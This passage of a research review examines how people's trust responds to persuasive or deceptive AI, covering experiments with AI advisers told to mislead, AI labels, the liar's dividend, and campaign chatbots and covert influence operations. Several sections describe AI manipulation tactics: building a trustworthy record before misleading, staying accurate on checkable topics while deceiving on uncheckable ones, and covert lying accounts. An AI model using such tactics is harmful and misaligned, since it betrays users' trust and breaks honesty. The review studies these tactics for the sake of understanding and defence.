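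In the first experiment, where students got feedback, the helpful AI's success rate when it disagreed with them rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. The mixed AI's fell from 77% to 54%, and the unhelpful AI's from 56% to 35%. The unhelpful AI's rate was 61% in the fifth conversation, but students were much less sure of their answer to that question than to the earlier ones, so the increase doesn't mean that trust recovered. In the second experiment, where students got no feedback, success rates didn't change systematically over the first four conversations.

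Because of how the researchers chose the early questions, a student could fail to notice that an AI had answered all four wrong. Each student had felt sure about all four but had got two right and two wrong. A helpful AI agreed with the two right answers and disputed the two wrong ones, while an unhelpful AI did the reverse. Both kinds of AI therefore agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so the student could tell which kind it was only by learning the correct answers.

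Students did resist some of the false claims. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, the AI persuaded 81% of the students it disagreed with when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. But rejecting a false claim didn't make them warier of the AI later. The researchers suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

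This may explain why Liu and colleagues' quiz takers could learn without feedback. Someone who knows that the Amazon is the longest river in South America can be sure that a partner arguing for the Oiticica is wrong. On the harder questions, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so they had less reason to trust their certainty. Liu and colleagues' participants also had money at stake and twice as many conversations to learn from.

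Even after feedback confirmed four of its errors, the unhelpful AI persuaded 61% of unsure students, whereas the researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance. These students rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many of them followed an AI they considered unreliable. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong, and thought honest mistakes and instructions to mislead were about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the AI had been told to mislead them.

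### High trust from the start

In the fourth experiment, participants were about equally sure of their answers to all five questions, so the first and last conversations are easier to compare. Everyone got feedback, and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, people switched answers 83% of the time if it was the AI and 50% if it was a human. The AI's better arguments may account for some of that gap, but people were clearly willing to follow the AI before it had a track record.

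The researchers conclude that trust in AI starts high and is "lost rather than gained". The high start is well supported, but trust may also be gained. In first conversations where the AI was equally likely to argue for a right or a wrong answer, people switched 74% of the time. By the fifth conversation, the rate was 55% for an AI with a mixed record and 90% for one with a helpful record, so trust seems to have risen about as much as it fell. The third experiment also suggests that trust can be gained, because a helpful AI persuaded 67% of the students who saw the answers and 38% of those who didn't. These comparisons are exploratory and the groups were small, but the results fit a simpler account in which trust starts high, moves in either direction when people see the answers, and otherwise stays about the same.

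Increased trust can be dangerous. In the third experiment, the 67% who switched gave up a correct answer for a false one, and the AI's good record made them more willing to do it. Feedback protects people from an AI that is often wrong, but it can leave them more exposed to one that is nearly always right and misleads them once. A manipulator could build a good record for this purpose. Human advisers gained much less from a good record (51% of people switched, compared with 45% after a mixed one), perhaps because they often explained even the right answers badly.

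### Longer exposure without feedback

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested a longer series of errors. They showed 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and its explanation, and asked them to rate their trust in it on a seven-point scale. Thirty of the answers were wrong, with explanations written to make them convincing. The procedure they describe didn't include telling people the right answers.

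Average trust fell from about 4.9 at the beginning to about 4.5 at the end. A statistical model estimated a smaller decline of 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 points over the whole series. The AI was wrong three-quarters of the time, yet people still trusted it slightly more than they distrusted it. Their trust in an answer did not detectably depend on whether the previous answer had been right.

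Fan and colleagues also report a much steeper fall, to about 2 points after people had detected ten wrong answers in a row. But they counted a wrong answer as detected whenever someone rated it 3 or lower. A person who gives ten low ratings in a row is likely to give another one, so this result is partly circular.

People's own knowledge did help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When they said they had relied on it, they gave right answers an average trust rating of 5.8 and wrong answers 4.5. When they said they had relied on the explanation, which they said about 65% of the time, the averages were 4.6 and 4.5.

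*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* is a useful contrast because its AI argued for the correct answer. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people discussed with the AI whether news items were real. Phrases of agreement in their writing, such as "you're right", rose from 23.0% to 28.5% (the paper also gives the starting figure as 20.9%), while signs of independent reasoning, such as "I think", stayed at about 7%. The researchers see this as a possible sign of overreliance, but it is reasonable to agree more with an AI that is usually right. Counting phrases is also a crude way to measure reasoning.

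In the same study, when people judged new items alone right after using the AI, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more of the fake ones. If relying on a good AI weakens people's own judgment, they will be less able to notice when an AI is wrong. But no group did the sessions without AI, so boredom or fatigue might have caused the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the AI, fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance. The participants' comments are also inconclusive, because the researchers use the same person's remarks to illustrate both growing skepticism and growing dependence.

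*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes data from 770 Italian adults who talked with an AI once a week for four weeks. Each person was kept on the same model and discussed the same topic each time, either climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, they rated how strongly they held their original view and how much the AI had changed it.

Participants' convictions stayed fairly stable in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, but that doesn't show that they learned to resist AI. The researchers instructed the models to point out fallacies in people's arguments rather than win them over to a particular position, and the chat window displayed suggestions for challenging the AI. There is also no sign that participants found out which of the AI's claims were accurate. Of the 2,644 people who registered,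 only 770 are in the final data, and those who disliked talking to an AI may have been more likely to drop out.

People who enjoy thinking hard were more persuaded in the Italian study but less persuaded in the first three experiments with helpful and unhelpful advisers, perhaps because careful thought can expose a wrong answer to a quiz question.

### How fast the truth arrives

In these studies, people became clearly warier of an AI when they could see that it was wrong, either because someone showed them the answer or because they already knew it. Feedback also helped readers learn to spot AI-written text. If this holds outside the laboratory, how fast people adapt should depend on how soon they learn the truth and how clearly it shows whether the AI was right. The table applies this to four kinds of question, and its last column contains predictions rather than findings.

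| Question | When the truth arrives | How clearly it reflects on the AI | Expected adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers | Seconds, if someone shows the answer | Very clearly | Quick |
| Purchases | Days to months | Partly, because buyers notice faults but never see the better product they missed | Quick for faulty goods, slow for biased recommendations |
| Health advice | Weeks to years | Poorly, because many ailments clear up whatever people do | Slow |
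| Political claims | Minutes for a simple fact, but years or never for the effects of a policy | Hardly at all, because so much else affects the outcome | Slow or absent |

People can be slow to learn whether health advice is good, even when they see every outcome. Suppose 80% of someone's minor ailments clear up within a week if they follow good advice, and 70% do if they follow bad advice. Over about 75 ailments, bad advice would lead to seven or eight fewer recoveries on average, which is twice the typical variation due to chance. At five ailments a year, it would take 15 years to have that many. By contrast, a student with an unhelpful adviser and an answer key had clear evidence after one conversation.

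Fan and colleagues' ratings partly fit this pattern. People trusted wrong answers more than right ones on biology and health questions (5.1 versus 4.8), but less on math and logic questions (4.0 versus 5.0). People can sometimes check a step of reasoning on the spot, but few can check a medical fact that way. People also trusted wrong answers less on politics and history, which seems not to fit, but those were exam questions with settled answers, unlike most political arguments.

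A persuader could exploit these differences by being accurate about things people can check and misleading about things they can't. Someone whose chatbot always gives good cooking advice might trust it about a tax proposal. The experiments don't show whether trust carries over like this, because the helpful adviser's record was based on the same kinds of questions as the test.

People can also learn from others who see more cases. A product tester can compare the recommended phone with the ones the chatbot left out, and a medical researcher can compare thousands of patients. Friestad and Wright argued that people pick up much of their persuasion knowledge secondhand. Where outcomes are slow or unclear, that may be the only way they can adapt.

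### Does a few minutes of testing tell us about years of use?

One objection is that these experiments were very short. In the first experiment with helpful and unhelpful advisers, the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes, and students had all five in one session with no reward for being right. Real users have more at stake, and they have hundreds of conversations over several years, which gives them time to notice errors, hear about other people's bad experiences and learn which topics an AI handles badly.

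However, many of the participants had probably used chatbots before. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* cites an estimate that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week. If ordinary use made people skeptical, participants should have been skeptical in the first conversation, but they followed the AI readily. Their experience may have given them good reason to trust it, since ordinary chatbots usually get questions like these right, but that experience doesn't prepare people for a chatbot instructed to deceive them.

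Time alone doesn't guarantee learning either. Eight months of phishing tests with immediate feedback barely improved hospital employees' performance. Long use could even increase trust if people become attached to an assistant.

Better models may also slow this kind of learning, because users will see fewer errors. Suppose someone asks an AI ten questions a week and can check every answer. If one answer in ten is wrong, they will catch an error about once a week. If one in a thousand is wrong, they will catch one about every two years. They are better off with the more accurate AI, but after five years they will probably have seen fewer confirmed errors than a student with an unhelpful adviser saw in four short conversations.

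## When distrust spreads to honest messages

People who can't check a chatbot's claims, and who seldom find out when it has misled them, can still become more suspicious of everything they read. This is the easiest way to adapt because it takes no training or knowledge of the topic. In signal detection terms, they lower their criterion for judging a message manipulative, so they catch more manipulative messages but also reject more honest ones. Whether this helps them overall depends on how common manipulation is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

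### When more suspicion pays

Suppose an audience rejects 60% of manipulative messages and 20% of honest ones. If 1 message in 100 is manipulative, then out of 10,000 messages the audience rejects 60 manipulative ones and 1,980 honest ones, so only about 3% of the rejected messages are manipulative. If 1 message in 5 is manipulative, the audience rejects 1,200 manipulative messages and 1,600 honest ones, so the share rises to about 43%, even though the audience is no better at telling the two apart.

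Now suppose a scare leads people to reject 80 of every 100 manipulative messages and 40 of every 100 honest ones. When 1 message in 100 is manipulative, they reject 99 more honest messages for each extra manipulative one they catch. That makes sense only if falling for a manipulative message is at least 99 times as bad as missing an honest one. When 1 in 5 is manipulative, they reject only four more honest messages for each extra manipulative one they catch.

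More generally, a manipulative message is more likely than an honest one to look very suspicious. A reader does best to reject a message when

how many times more likely > (honest messages ÷ manipulative messages) × (cost of rejecting an honest one ÷ cost of accepting a manipulative one)

The table applies this rule to the same audience, whose d′ is about 1.1.

| Manipulative messages | Cost of accepting one, compared with rejecting an honest message | Manipulative messages the audience should reject | Honest messages it should reject |
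|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | The same | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1 in 100 | 100 times as high | 71% | 30% |
| 1 in 5 | The same | 24% | 3% |
| 1 in 5 | 10 times as high | 92% | 61% |

In the first row, people do best to believe almost every message, because their judgment is too poor to pick out the rare dishonest one. In the last row, they do best to reject most honest messages along with the dishonest ones. Both policies can suit the same person, who might trust a chatbot about a film but not about where to move a pension.

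People rarely know how common manipulation is, and they may well overestimate it. *Echoes of Doubt* cites research showing that people encounter misinformation online less often than commonly assumed, while public concern about it is fairly high. Experience may not correct the mistake, because people who ignore an honest message usually don't find out that it was honest, while those who believe a misleading one sometimes discover their error.

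### Doubt about true claims

Efforts to fight misinformation can make people doubt true information too. In 2022, researchers tested this on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant saw two mock Facebook posts. The control group's posts were unrelated to misinformation. The other six groups saw fact-checks, tips for spotting unreliable news or news coverage of misinformation, with two versions of each. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale.

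In the United States, five of the six kinds of post lowered belief in the false statements by 0.14 to 0.37 points, and four of the six lowered belief in the true ones by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, four kinds lowered belief in true statements, but only the fact-checks clearly lowered belief in false ones. The Hong Kong results were not statistically significant.

The American fact-checks reduced belief in false statements much more than in true ones, but they could still remove more justified belief than misplaced belief, because people see far more true statements than false ones. One kind of fact-check lowered belief by 0.35 points for false statements and 0.11 for true ones. If 1 statement in 100 is false, it would remove 0.35 points of misplaced belief and more than 10 points of justified belief, spread over 99 true statements. The harm didn't last, at least in the United States,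 where all the effects had disappeared a week later. Five statements are also very few for measuring how well people tell true from false.

AI labels can also make people distrust honest messages. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, Americans rated 16 headlines for accuracy or said how willing they would be to share them. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for labeling it false. The AI label lowered ratings of true headlines about as much as ratings of false ones. Yet without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines as slightly more accurate than the human originals.

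The second experiment showed that the label lowered belief because participants assumed "AI-generated" meant AI had written the whole article. The label had no detectable effect when Altay and Gilardi told participants that AI had only polished the style of a journalist's article, or that it had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. Specifying AI's role on the label might therefore avoid some of the unnecessary doubt.

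These results seem to conflict with those of Gallegos and colleagues, who found that an AI label didn't make policy messages less persuasive or believable. In *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, Hedrih (2026) points out that those messages were deliberately factual and logical, which may have protected them from the usual doubts about AI. A bare headline also gives readers little to judge besides its source.

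Neither experiment found that AI labels also changed people's ratings of unlabeled headlines or their trust in the news.

### Wrongly accused of using AI

Some of the headlines that Altay and Gilardi labeled as AI-generated were written by people. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of these headlines by about 2.1 points and people's willingness to share them by about 3.6, similar to its effect on headlines that AI had written. A wrong label therefore harms honest writers even when what they write is true.

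Wrong accusations are likely to be common when ordinary readers rely on their own judgment. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays. If readers did as well as the people in Russell and colleagues' study who didn't use AI for writing, they would correctly accuse 57 writers and wrongly accuse 468. Readers as accurate as the study's experts would wrongly accuse 27. A detector that flagged only 1% of human-written essays would wrongly flag nine.

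These mistakes probably affect some writers more than others. Jakesch and colleagues found that readers tend to take long words and grammatical errors as signs of AI, so people who write formally or are still learning the language may attract more suspicion than people who write casually. The consequences can also be much worse than a headline losing a little credibility. A student whose teacher wrongly suspects cheating could fail a course, and may have no way to prove they wrote the essay.

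### The liar's dividend

Once people know that AI can fake evidence, a guilty person can claim that real evidence is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such a claim the "liar's dividend". According to the Wikipedia article *Liar's dividend*, a lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who was charged with bringing a handgun to the US Capitol during the January 6 riot, argued that the evidence against Reffitt might be AI-generated.

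Five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022 tested whether this works for politicians. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive. In most of the experiments, the politician then either did not respond or falsely called the story fake. One version of the false claim stressed how hard it is now to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

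When people had read about the scandal, the two versions of the claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. The claims won some support even from people who favored the other party. When people had seen the scandal on video, the claims made no clear difference in three of four tests.

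It isn't clear how much of this dividend comes from modern worries about fakes. In one experiment, calling the story misinformation earned politicians more support than apologizing did, but not significantly more than a plain denial, and politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes (AI-made recordings of things that never happened). Claims of misinformation may also raise support without convincing people that the story is false. Only the last experiment, which used a clearer question, found that they lowered belief in the scandal.

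The protection that video gave may be weakening. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) concludes from a newer experiment that politicians can discredit genuine recordings by calling them fake. Awareness of deepfakes has also grown. In the first of the American experiments, 22% of participants had never heard of them, compared with 8% less than two years later. Learning that video can be faked helps people reject fakes, but it also makes them more likely to believe a liar who says a real video is fake.

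People can mistake a real video for a fake even when no one has falsely called it one. *Liar's dividend* notes that so many AI-generated videos circulated during the 2026 Iran war that people took real ones for fakes, including one from Israel's prime minister.

### Turning to a trusted source

People who doubt more can also become choosier about where they get information. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In early 2025, 17,199 of its readers, nearly all subscribers, took one of two short quizzes. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which were AI-generated. The other asked which countries similar, real pictures were taken in. Readers got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz and 88% in the other.

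Readers who took the AI quiz became more concerned about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. They also trusted every news source they were asked about slightly less, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Yet they visited its website about 2.5% more often over the next three days. Five months later, the share who were still subscribers was about one percentage point higher. Because so few people cancel, that amounted to a third fewer cancellations.

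People can trust a newspaper less and still read it more if they compare it with other sources. Suppose a reader thinks AI has made the newspaper a little less reliable and social media much less reliable. The newspaper then becomes more valuable to the reader because the alternatives have become worse. Campante and colleagues built an economic model on this idea, and their results fit the model.

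The extra visits came only from people who already read the newspaper a lot. So the quiz seems to have strengthened an existing habit and may do little for people who have no reliable source to return to. Someone who trusts a dishonest influencer might respond by relying on the influencer more. One of the researchers also works for the newspaper, which has a commercial interest in the result.

The increase in visits faded within a few weeks, and a survey of a different sample a year later found no effect on concern or trust. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) describes a larger experiment with a German news outlet in September 2025. That experiment has about 100,000 subscribers in three groups and should give a more reliable estimate.

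### When cover letters stop meaning much

Employers face a similar problem when AI can write a good job application for anyone. They used to learn something from a tailored cover letter because writing one took effort, and capable applicants were more willing to make that effort. Economists call such a letter a costly signal. If a machine can write it in seconds, employers learn much less about the applicant from a good one.

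In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied written proposals on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. The researchers used a language model to score how well proposals for coding jobs fit the job description. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with bids between $30 and $250. After AI writing tools spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring. This was reasonable, because tailored proposals no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job.

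Galdin and Silbert simulated the pre-ChatGPT market without written proposals to estimate the effect of losing the signal completely. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, and without proposals they had little to justify their prices. These figures are for a hypothetical market in which proposals carry no information and employers find nothing to replace them.

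In the real market, employers partly replaced tailoring with reputation scores as a signal. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined 5.8 million bids on the same platform, from before and after it introduced an AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023. The link between tailoring and employers' replies weakened by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. The link between replies and workers' reputation scores, which are based on their past jobs, strengthened by 22%. The researchers found no change in the total number of people hired or in what employers paid.

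Employers began giving less weight to tailoring within the first month. But they couldn't see who had used the tool, and tailoring lost value even in proposals written without it. Some of those writers had probably used ChatGPT, but others had done the work themselves and got less credit for it. Relying more on reputation also favors established workers over newcomers, who may be just as good but have no past jobs to show.

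Other research also finds that AI makes applications less informative. In experiments reported by Columbia Business School, AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4% to 9%. In *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. That helps good writers only if recruiters can tell which high-quality letters people wrote.

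Employers can also ask for things that are harder to fake. In the Tuck School of Business article *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. The article also mentions live conversations and tests. These take more time than reading a letter, so they make the most sense for valuable jobs.

### A defense, a harm or a goal?

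General distrust protects people from manipulators who need to be believed, such as swindlers and dishonest campaigns, because people who doubt everything are harder to convince. This protection is worthwhile where manipulation is common and mistakes do serious harm, as with unexpected messages about money. But applied to most of what people read, general distrust would lead them to reject far more good information than bad.

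Disbelieving a message doesn't fully protect people from its influence. PsyPost describes an experiment with deepfake videos of politicians in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to think the footage was real but didn't undo the negative feelings it had created toward the politicians. Most of those feelings had faded by the end of the week.

Other manipulators benefit from distrust itself. Someone trying to escape the consequences of real evidence only needs people to doubt it. Syria's then president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days". Greater general suspicion makes people more vulnerable to this tactic, so they need some way to confirm that evidence is real. In one of the scandal experiments, a fact-check rejecting the politician's false claim removed the small gain in support that the claim had produced.

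So far, there is little evidence that these pressures are causing trust to collapse. The effects on belief in true statements were small and short-lived, AI labels didn't make people doubt unlabeled headlines, and politicians' false claims didn't reduce trust in the media compared with when they said nothing. But each experiment exposed people to doubt only briefly, and the effects might add up over years of exposure.

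The German readers and the employers on Freelancer.com relied more on sources or workers with a track record. This was a better response than doubting everything, since a track record is harder to fake than a picture or a letter. But manipulators can build one too, as the AI adviser did by giving students four right answers before misleading them.

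## Ignoring and refusing AI messages outside the laboratory

People who ignore a message don't have to decide whether to trust it. Someone who deletes a campaign's text message unread can't be persuaded by it, or by the chatbot that would have answered a reply. Evidence about this defense has to come from outside the laboratory, where people are free to ignore a message.

### Unanswered calls and ignored banners

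People have similarly come to pay less attention to older channels, such as the telephone. The response rate for the Pew Research Center's telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. In a 2020 Pew survey, about eight in ten Americans said they generally didn't answer calls from unknown numbers. They avoid scammers this way, but they also miss calls from pollsters and occasionally from hospitals.

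Banner advertisements had a similar history. When AT&T ran one of the first on the website HotWired in 1994, a reported 44% of the people who saw it clicked. Typical banners now get clicks from well under 1% of viewers. The drop in clicks exaggerates the drop in attention, because much of the early interest was probably novelty and people can notice a banner without clicking on it.

Political campaigns have moved from one channel to another as voters stopped responding. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, Josh Justice, who runs a texting company, says political texting expanded greatly in 2020, after landlines died out and people grew suspicious of strangers at the door. Jessica Alter, whose nonprofit helps Democrats with digital marketing, says texts worked until campaigns overused them. People take a while to start ignoring a new channel, but they eventually do,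 even without getting better at judging the messages.

### Chatbot texts in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns added chatbots to texting when voters were already getting many campaign texts. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day using campaign-approved material. The chatbots record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

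Few voters replied to political messages from AI. One campaign said 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, according to the CBS News report cited in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate used a chatbot to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

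Companies that sell these chatbots can make the response rate sound better. A partner at one of them, Vector Political, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond, but also that the company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. Both statements could be true if the company texts each voter several times or doesn't count a brief reply as a conversation.

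These rates are only somewhat below the 2.15% that the direct mail industry once reported, so they may be normal for messages from strangers. They also don't show that people were refusing AI, because a person usually writes and sends the first text, and the chatbot takes over only if the voter replies. Many people who ignored these texts didn't know that AI was involved. A campaign could measure any extra reluctance to talk to AI by randomly offering some voters a chatbot and others a volunteer.

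A low response rate greatly limits how many votes a persuasive chatbot can win. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% reply. If each of those 17,000 conversations has a 5% chance of producing a lasting supporter, the campaign gains about 850 people. But Tadepalli reports that only 10% to 20% of people who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If only those longer conversations worked, the gain would be about 85 to 170 people, enough to matter only in a very close race.

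### Advertisements made with AI

Campaigns also spent heavily on ads made with AI. By early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 such ads, up from 33 in May, with total spending of just under $80 million. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) gives a higher total for October. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that spending had risen more than 3,000-fold since 2024 and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

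Tadepalli attributes the $187 million to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), which also reports that all political ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October. Known AI ads therefore made up less than 3% of that spending.

The true share is higher. The project finds AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own search for visible signs of AI. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, co-director Michael Franz explains that the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses, because the federal government and many states don't require labels. Rogelberg reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, so viewers who wanted to ignore AI-made ads would often have had to recognize them without a label.

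The AI-generated political ads don't seem to have achieved much. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas, though he might have won by more without the deepfakes. The ads are poor evidence about chatbots, because an AI-made video can't answer a viewer's objections, and a person may have chosen its argument.

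### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot. They ran an advertisement on Meta's social media platforms offering $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two. Many of the others probably scrolled past without reading the offer, so the figures don't show how many refused to discuss politics with an AI. A campaign using a chatbot would also lose people who scroll past its advertisements.

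The researchers used such tests to estimate the cost of persuading one voter, which is the cost of reaching a person divided by the chance of persuading them. For the chatbot, they assumed a 5% chance, because support for the policy in their first survey experiment was still about 5 percentage points higher a month later.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed chance of persuading them | Cost per persuaded voter |
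|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an ad offering no payment | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the paid-survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |
| YouTube video ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |

The last two columns assume that the chatbot keeps its whole laboratory effect in the outside world, while the video ad keeps only 1%. Chen and colleagues took the 1% from a survey of 12 experts, where it was the lowest answer. The median answer was 14%, which would lower the video ad's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot is cheaper only if video ads keep less than about 2% of their effect.

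The chatbot's effect may also shrink outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues found that people on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came from Meta. The $53 estimate assumes that someone who wrote one message was as persuaded as a participant in the experiments, where the median conversation included four. Counting only the 73 people who wrote at least two messages raises the estimate to about $74. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who came to support a policy, which may not change how they vote.

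The number of people willing to talk also limits a campaign more than cost does, so spending more money wouldn't help much once it had reached all of them. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so reaching every one would add about 5,500 supporters. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the $1 offer to 130 million Americans would add about 57,000.

### The penalty for using AI

People may also penalize a campaign for trying to persuade them with AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 3,600 participants to name a political issue they cared about and to judge descriptions of contact from a campaign on the opposite side. The table shows how much the ratings changed, on seven-point scales, when a chatbot replaced a human campaigner.

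| Rating | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the contact | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organization responsible | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Intention to avoid campaign contact in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

People disapproved of the chatbot but were just as willing to talk to it as to a person, so dislike of AI may not be the main reason that campaign chatbots get few replies. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, perhaps because arguing with a machine is less awkward. A campaign might therefore use AI to reach some people who would refuse to talk to a volunteer.

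If a chatbot makes people want to avoid campaigns in general, honest campaigns that use volunteers could lose some of their audience too. But the participants only imagined being contacted, and all of them had signed up to take surveys, so their stated intentions may not match what they would do if a real campaign text interrupted them.

The penalty also gives campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study by a political consultants' foundation in which voters were more distrustful of videos with an AI disclaimer, whether the videos were real or fake. Companies selling chatbots told NPR that their clients don't like to say publicly that they use them. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. Where no such rule applies, people may not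 know that a campaign is using AI, so they can't penalize it for doing so.

### Covert influence operations

Covert operations avoid the penalty, but many have had trouble finding an audience. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on foreign groups that used its models for propaganda. The report rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads, and none scored above 2. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

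That report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker, and it covers only operations that OpenAI caught. Careless operators are easier to catch, so successful operations may be missing from the sample. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell its chips to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, which is plausible, but nobody measured their effect.

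The clearest counterexample is the University of Zurich's covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, in which AI accounts changed users' minds. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, considers it more realistic than most experiments because the accounts lied freely, as a real manipulator would. But it was less realistic in another way, because the forum's members had invited arguments and were paying attention from the start.

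### Why laboratory persuasion hasn't shown up

Tadepalli argues that AI's success in the laboratory, where it has beaten champion debaters, has not carried over to the real world. Participants in experiments volunteer their attention and tend to trust the AI by default, and Tadepalli suspects that they don't hold their views very strongly. Outside the laboratory, a persuader has to interrupt people who would rather be doing something else. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher quoted in The Spokesman-Review, also expects it to be very hard to get people to engage with political chatbots outside experiments.

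Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought, reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion. He estimates that AI is more persuasive than an ordinary person but less persuasive than an ordinary professional, such as a salesperson. The experiments suggest a higher level, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have accomplished in the world. The gap is partly due to his broader definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships, shaping what a whole society talks about and inventing ideologies. A 14-minute conversation about one policy doesn't test these abilities.

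Judging by the response rates alone, laboratory results probably overstate what a campaign can achieve by contacting strangers. It is harder to say how much AI persuasion has happened, and the election results don't help much. Tadepalli reasons that if AI messages had changed minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, since they paid for most of the AI ads. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

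But even if the known AI ads had been twice as effective as ordinary ones, the extra effect would have been the same as increasing all political advertising by less than 3%. That is too small to detect when polls are off by four points. The ads also ran for months, so the polls would already have reflected much of their effect. And we can't know how Republicans would have done without the ads.

Successful covert persuasion would also be hard to detect. The r/ChangeMyView accounts ran for months before most members learned of them, so the absence of exposed campaigns is only weak evidence that none are under way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that large-scale covert persuasion is happening, and a 30% chance that someone would have exposed it by now if it were. If no one has, that person should lower the 20% to about 15%. Larger campaigns are more likely to be exposed, so very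 large effects are less plausible than small ones.

Low reach may also have little to do with skepticism about AI. A woman in Ohio told NPR she got up to five political texts a day and found them extremely annoying. She also said she couldn't tell who was behind them, so annoyance and distrust can be hard to separate. Still, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results on willingness suggest that crowding is a cause, as does the history of phone calls and banner ads.

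Why people refuse AI messages affects how long the defense will last. If they distrust AI, they will probably refuse AI persuaders in new channels too. If they are just tired of political texts, a campaign that finds a less crowded channel may get their attention again, at least until other campaigns follow. Simon expects attention to remain a bottleneck for the foreseeable future, but that could change if people start conversations with AI persuaders on their own initiative.

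### When people ask the AI

Ignoring unwanted messages doesn't protect people who go to a chatbot for advice. They have chosen the conversation, are attentive, and usually expect help rather than persuasion. Their situation is much more like a laboratory study than receiving a campaign text is.

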